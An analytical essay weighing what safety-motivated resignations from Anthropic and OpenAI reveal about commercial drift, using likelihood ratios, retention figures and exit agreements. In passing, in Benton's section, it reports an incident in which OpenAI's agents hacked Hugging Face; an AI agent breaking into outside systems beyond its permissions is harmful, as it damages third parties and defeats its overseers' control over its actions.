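How much a resignation shows about a company depends mostly on how specific the person is, and also on whether they were in a position to see what they describe. If a researcher says that managers withheld computing power they had promised, colleagues can contradict the claim and reporters can check it, which they can't do with a statement that it is hard to live by one's values.

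Someone who gives up a lot of money to leave a company probably believes what they say about it, but they can still be wrong. Whether they were free to speak matters mainly when interpreting what they left out. Support from other people is stronger evidence if they saw something for themselves than if they merely agree with a post they have read.

The table applies these tests to Sharma and three others.

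| | Sharma | Jan Leike | Jacob Coxon | Joe Benton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Anthropic, February 2026 | OpenAI, May 2024 | Anthropic, September 2026 | Anthropic, August 2026 |
| Main charge | People constantly face pressure to set aside what matters most | Safety came second to products | AI companies care more about winning than about safety | Competition makes every leading company underinvest in safety |
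| Position | Led a safety research team | Led alignment research | Trained models for four months | Safety researcher |
| Known financial cost | None made public | None made public | All his Anthropic shares | None made public |
| What he did next | Planned to write and study poetry | Joined Anthropic | Campaigned for slower AI development | Joined METR |

### Leike's charge against OpenAI

Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team. Fortune (2024) reported that he said OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" in recent years. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, until they reached "a breaking point". According to The Decoder's report on his departure, his team sometimes had to fight for computing power that OpenAI had promised.

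Leike alleged commercial drift when he described a change over time, blamed products for it, named a resource that safety work had lost, and connected the dispute to his decision to leave. Sharma did none of these things in his letter. Leike was also well placed to know whether his own team was short of computing power.

Leike soon had a stake in OpenAI's reputation, because he joined a competitor. The *'Anthropic' directory* on Gwern.net lists his post of 28 May 2024, less than two weeks after he criticised OpenAI, in which he wrote that he was excited to continue the Superalignment mission at Anthropic. But since he had just quit over safety, he evidently thought Anthropic took it more seriously, and he was still leading safety research there when Sharma left. He might also have stayed because he thought he could do more good inside, so this is only modest evidence against severe drift.

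### Coxon and Benton

Coxon gave up more than most people who resign over safety. In Axios' *Scoop*, he explained that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He said he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, but he criticised both companies.

PBS reported that Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of focusing more on beating each other and foreign competitors than on safety. His main worry was recursive self-improvement, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, not on a safety team.

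However, Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was afraid it would, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also thought people sometimes used an excessive fear of OpenAI and China to justify pushing ahead. Coxon had good reason to mention a broken safety rule if he knew of one. But four months is too short to notice a gradual decline, and someone who trains models may not see how the company decides whether to release them.

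Benton (2026) wrote *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* about two weeks after leaving. He said that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety because "the cost of falling behind is too high", and stressed that this was "not about one particular company". He thought luck was part of the reason Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the one in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

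Benton's account makes it more likely that the pressures Sharma described were real. It doesn't show that Anthropic's standards fell, because a company can spend too little on safety from the start. If every company faces the same pressure, a researcher at any of them could have written Sharma's sentence.

Some of Coxon's former colleagues publicly agreed with him. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said that the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Both know the subject, but they are not fully independent of each other, because Hubinger had been Benton's manager. They also confirmed that they think the technology is dangerous, but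 not that Anthropic had become less careful with it.

The size of a resignation post's audience doesn't indicate how much the resignation shows about the company. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, whereas Leike's had 6.1 million and Sharma's about one million in its first 48 hours. Yet Leike made the most specific charge of the three. Lichtenberg cited the idea of an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, but this can happen as easily with a true warning as with a false one.

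### Has anyone confirmed what Sharma wrote?

Amodei confirmed part of the claim when he spoke of intense commercial pressure soon after Sharma left. The closest thing to confirmation of a decline came in November, when Nolan (2026) cited three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. They said the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision of AI systems that "put safety and humans at the center".

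Unlike Sharma, these sources described a change. But they were anonymous, and Nolan gave no example from them of a safety rule that Anthropic had relaxed. Anthropic also grew from roughly 2,000 employees when Sharma left to more than 5,000 by November, so the sources may have been describing conditions that arose after he left.

### The other departures of February 2026

Sharma's resignation seemed more significant because many other people left AI companies at about the same time. The Decoder likened it to a pattern at OpenAI, where safety researchers had left over concerns that the company was putting revenue growth first. Tech Brew attributed the week's exits to ethical concerns.

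That explanation fits few of the cases well. It fits Zoë Hitzig's, since she objected to OpenAI's advertising. But OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, in January after she had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The company accused her of discriminating against a male employee and told The Wall Street Journal that her dismissal was unrelated to any concern she had raised. She called the accusation "absolutely false", CNN noted. If she is right, her case might be stronger evidence about OpenAI than a resignation would be, because the company would have removed a critic.

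OpenAI broke up its seven-person mission alignment team, but its leader, Joshua Achiam, stayed on as "chief futurist". xAI co-founders Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba left with friendly messages and no complaint about safety. Elon Musk said he had reorganised the company to help it grow faster, which "unfortunately required parting ways with some people".

Anthropic's other departures look even less like a protest. Harsh Mehta and Behnam Neyshabur left to start something new. Dylan Scandinaro, who left to run preparedness at OpenAI, warned of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" from AI, as Hawley reported, but he gave this as a reason to get on with the work. A researcher whose main worry was commercial pressure would be unlikely to choose OpenAI just as it was introducing advertisements, although the job may have offered Scandinaro more influence.

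There may have been a pattern of departures at OpenAI, but Sharma's is the only one at Anthropic that could be part of one. Employees who stay rarely get news coverage, but Axios reported that most people at these companies were still confident that they could steer the technology safely.

### Was turnover unusually high?

The available figures suggest that Anthropic kept its staff better than its rivals. Fortune (2025) reported an analysis by SignalFire, a venture capital firm, that put retention at 80% for Anthropic, 78% for Google DeepMind and 67% for OpenAI. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, these are the shares of people who joined between 2021 and early 2023 who were still there two years later. Engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way. SignalFire's researchers thought some of this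 was natural for a "hot new startup".

If 20% of staff leave over two years, about 11% leave each year (0.89 × 0.89 is roughly 0.8). That is close to normal for the industry. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) put yearly attrition among engineers at large technology companies at about 9%. That report gave no retention figure for Anthropic, so the older 20% figure is only a rough guide. At 11% a year, a company of 2,000 people would lose about four every week.

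Hawley's article named four departures from Anthropic over roughly six weeks. Ordinary turnover would have produced about 24 in that time, so these numbers show no sign of an exodus. But they don't show whether the people who mattered most for safety were leaving faster than others, and nobody has published figures for safety staff alone.

*Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in November the investor Paul Kedrosky estimated that the median employee had been at Anthropic for about nine months. Fast hiring can produce a median this short without many departures. If a company grows from 2,000 to 5,000 people, at least three in five of its employees must be new, even if nobody leaves. But the estimate does suggest that by November, fewer than half of Anthropic's employees had been there long enough to compare it with the company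 Sharma left.

### How to interpret what Sharma did not say

Sharma mentioned confidentiality agreements, which stop employees from revealing internal information. A non-disparagement agreement goes further by stopping someone from criticising a company, even using public facts. Either can make silence hard to interpret, because the person may be withholding internal information or criticism.

OpenAI's exit terms used to be unusually harsh. Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* reported that people who left without signing a non-disparagement agreement could lose equity that had already vested. Altman, the chief executive, said the company had never enforced this and that he hadn't known about it. OpenAI later told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Releases Former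 Employees From Controversial Exit Agreements*. Leike made his charge before then, so he may have taken a financial risk by speaking.

Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that it had put non-disparagement terms into its severance agreements by default, and into some employment contracts outside the United States. It said it had never tied the terms to vested equity, had begun removing them that June, and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. It also said anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so. One former employee objected that the original agreement had explicitly forbidden any mention of its existence.

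Sharma left about twenty months after Anthropic began removing non-disparagement terms, and there is no public evidence that he had signed any. He openly mentioned his confidentiality agreements, so he would probably have mentioned a non-disparagement agreement too. Coxon, Benton and Shaya Zarkesh all criticised the company or its strategy in public later that year.

Sharma could therefore probably have written, as Leike did, that safety had come second to products. He chose milder words, which is some evidence that he did not hold the stronger view. His omission of details is weaker evidence, because his agreements may have prevented him from giving any.

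Silence under a strict confidentiality agreement gives an outsider almost no evidence about whether there was drift. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 60% of people who had seen serious drift would describe it if they were free to, and that 5% of people who had seen none would allege it anyway. Silence would then be 0.4/0.95, or about 0.42, times as likely if there had been drift as if there had not. Someone who had thought drift as likely as not would lower that estimate to about 30%. If a confidentiality agreement cut the 60% to 10% and the 5% to 2%, the ratio would be 0.9/0.98, or about 0.92, and the estimate would fall only to 48%.

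Sharma's silence since February is weak evidence too. Before the letter spread, he had already planned a quiet period, and he may have stayed quiet because he enjoyed it. He may also still own Anthropic shares, which would give him a reason not to damage the company, though he has not said whether he does.

### A worked example

The same arithmetic can be applied to the letter as a whole. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. To update a belief, one multiplies the odds by this ratio:

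odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone thought on 8 February that there was a 50% chance Anthropic had drifted, or odds of 1 to 1. If a company that had drifted were twice as likely to produce a letter like Sharma's as one that hadn't drifted, the odds would become 2 to 1, or 67%. If the ratio were only 1.2, they would become 1.2 to 1, or 55%. The numbers here and in the table are illustrative, and the table's ratio of 10 stands for a direct and detailed accusation.

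| Belief in drift beforehand | After a ratio of 1.2 | After a ratio of 2 | After a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 33% | 71% |
| 50% | 55% | 67% | 91% |
| 80% | 83% | 89% | 98% |

The ratio for Sharma's letter seems closer to 1.2 than to 2. People at any ambitious company face pressure to set aside their values, so the critical passage would not be very surprising even if Anthropic's standards had held. His praise for his colleagues' decisions lowers the ratio a little, and the footnote about the two confidential documents raises it.

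Reporters are also more likely to write about a striking resignation letter than a dull one. If 200 people leave a company in a year, and each has a 1% chance of writing something that sounds like a veiled warning, the chance of at least one such letter is 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). This overstates the point for Sharma, since few of those 200 would have led a safety team, but it is a reason to be less surprised that such a letter exists.

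### Why the deals count only once

Gulf money and the defence contracts may be evidence of drift, but people already knew about them when Sharma resigned. Anyone who found them troubling should have judged drift more likely when that news came out.

Suppose a reader started at odds of 1 to 2 (33%) and thought the deals doubled them to 1 to 1 (50%). The letter, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, should then raise the reader's estimate to 55%. If the reader instead decides that Sharma must have meant the deals, treats the letter as confirmation of them, and doubles the odds again, the estimate rises to 71% (2.4 to 1). That is a mistake, because the reader has learned nothing new about either deal.

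The letter would have added to this evidence if Sharma had linked the deals to a weaker test or safeguard. He did not, and the deals may instead make the letter weaker evidence of drift, because they could have troubled him even if Anthropic had kept every safety rule. The more likely that is, the less the letter shows about safety standards.

The letter seems to support more than one theory. The Decoder read it as a sign of commercialisation. Kara (2026), in *Resignation of Mrinank Sharma from Anthropic and the Future of AI Safety*, later took it as a signal of growing state pressure on AI companies, with defence demands beginning to override ethical safeguards. If the letter fits both theories equally well, it gives no reason to prefer either.

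### Three explanations for Sharma's departure

Sharma may have left because Anthropic's standards had fallen, because of a tension between its values and its ambitions that had been there since he joined, or because he wanted a different vocation. We would expect to see different things under each explanation.

| | If standards had fallen | If the tension was always there | If his vocation had changed |
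|---|---|---|---|
| What he would write about Anthropic | That it had got worse | That living by its values had always been hard | Little, and mostly kind |
| When he would leave | Soon after a decision he thought wrong | At any time, once he was tired of it | After finishing a piece of work |
| What he would do next | Safety work elsewhere, or campaigning | Almost anything | Something outside AI research |
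| What he would ask of colleagues | To reverse a decision | To be more honest and accountable | Nothing |

Sharma's phrase "throughout my time here" best fits a lasting tension. So does his work on internal accountability, although he might have done that work in response to a decline. His plans to study poetry and lead groups fit a change of vocation. By contrast, Leike and Benton both went straight to other organisations that work on AI safety, and Coxon spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's offices in November.

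Sharma's interest in poetry predated the events of early 2026. In a footnote to his resignation letter, he recalled reading Mary Oliver's poem *The Journey* to colleagues on a team retreat in August 2024. The poem is about someone who finally realises what they have to do and sets out to do it. He attached the footnote to the sentence explaining how his own decision had become clear.

The explanations can overlap. A person who has spent two years struggling with the same pressures may well start to imagine another life, and a bad decision by the company could finally make them choose it. Someone badly disillusioned by falling standards might also give up on AI altogether instead of moving to another safety team. But a lasting tension and a change of vocation together account for everything in the letter, without assuming a decline that Sharma never mentioned.

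His two confidential documents could change this assessment. If he complained in them that Anthropic had abandoned a safety practice, drift would be much more likely. If he described trade-offs the company had faced since 2023, the case for a lasting tension would be stronger.
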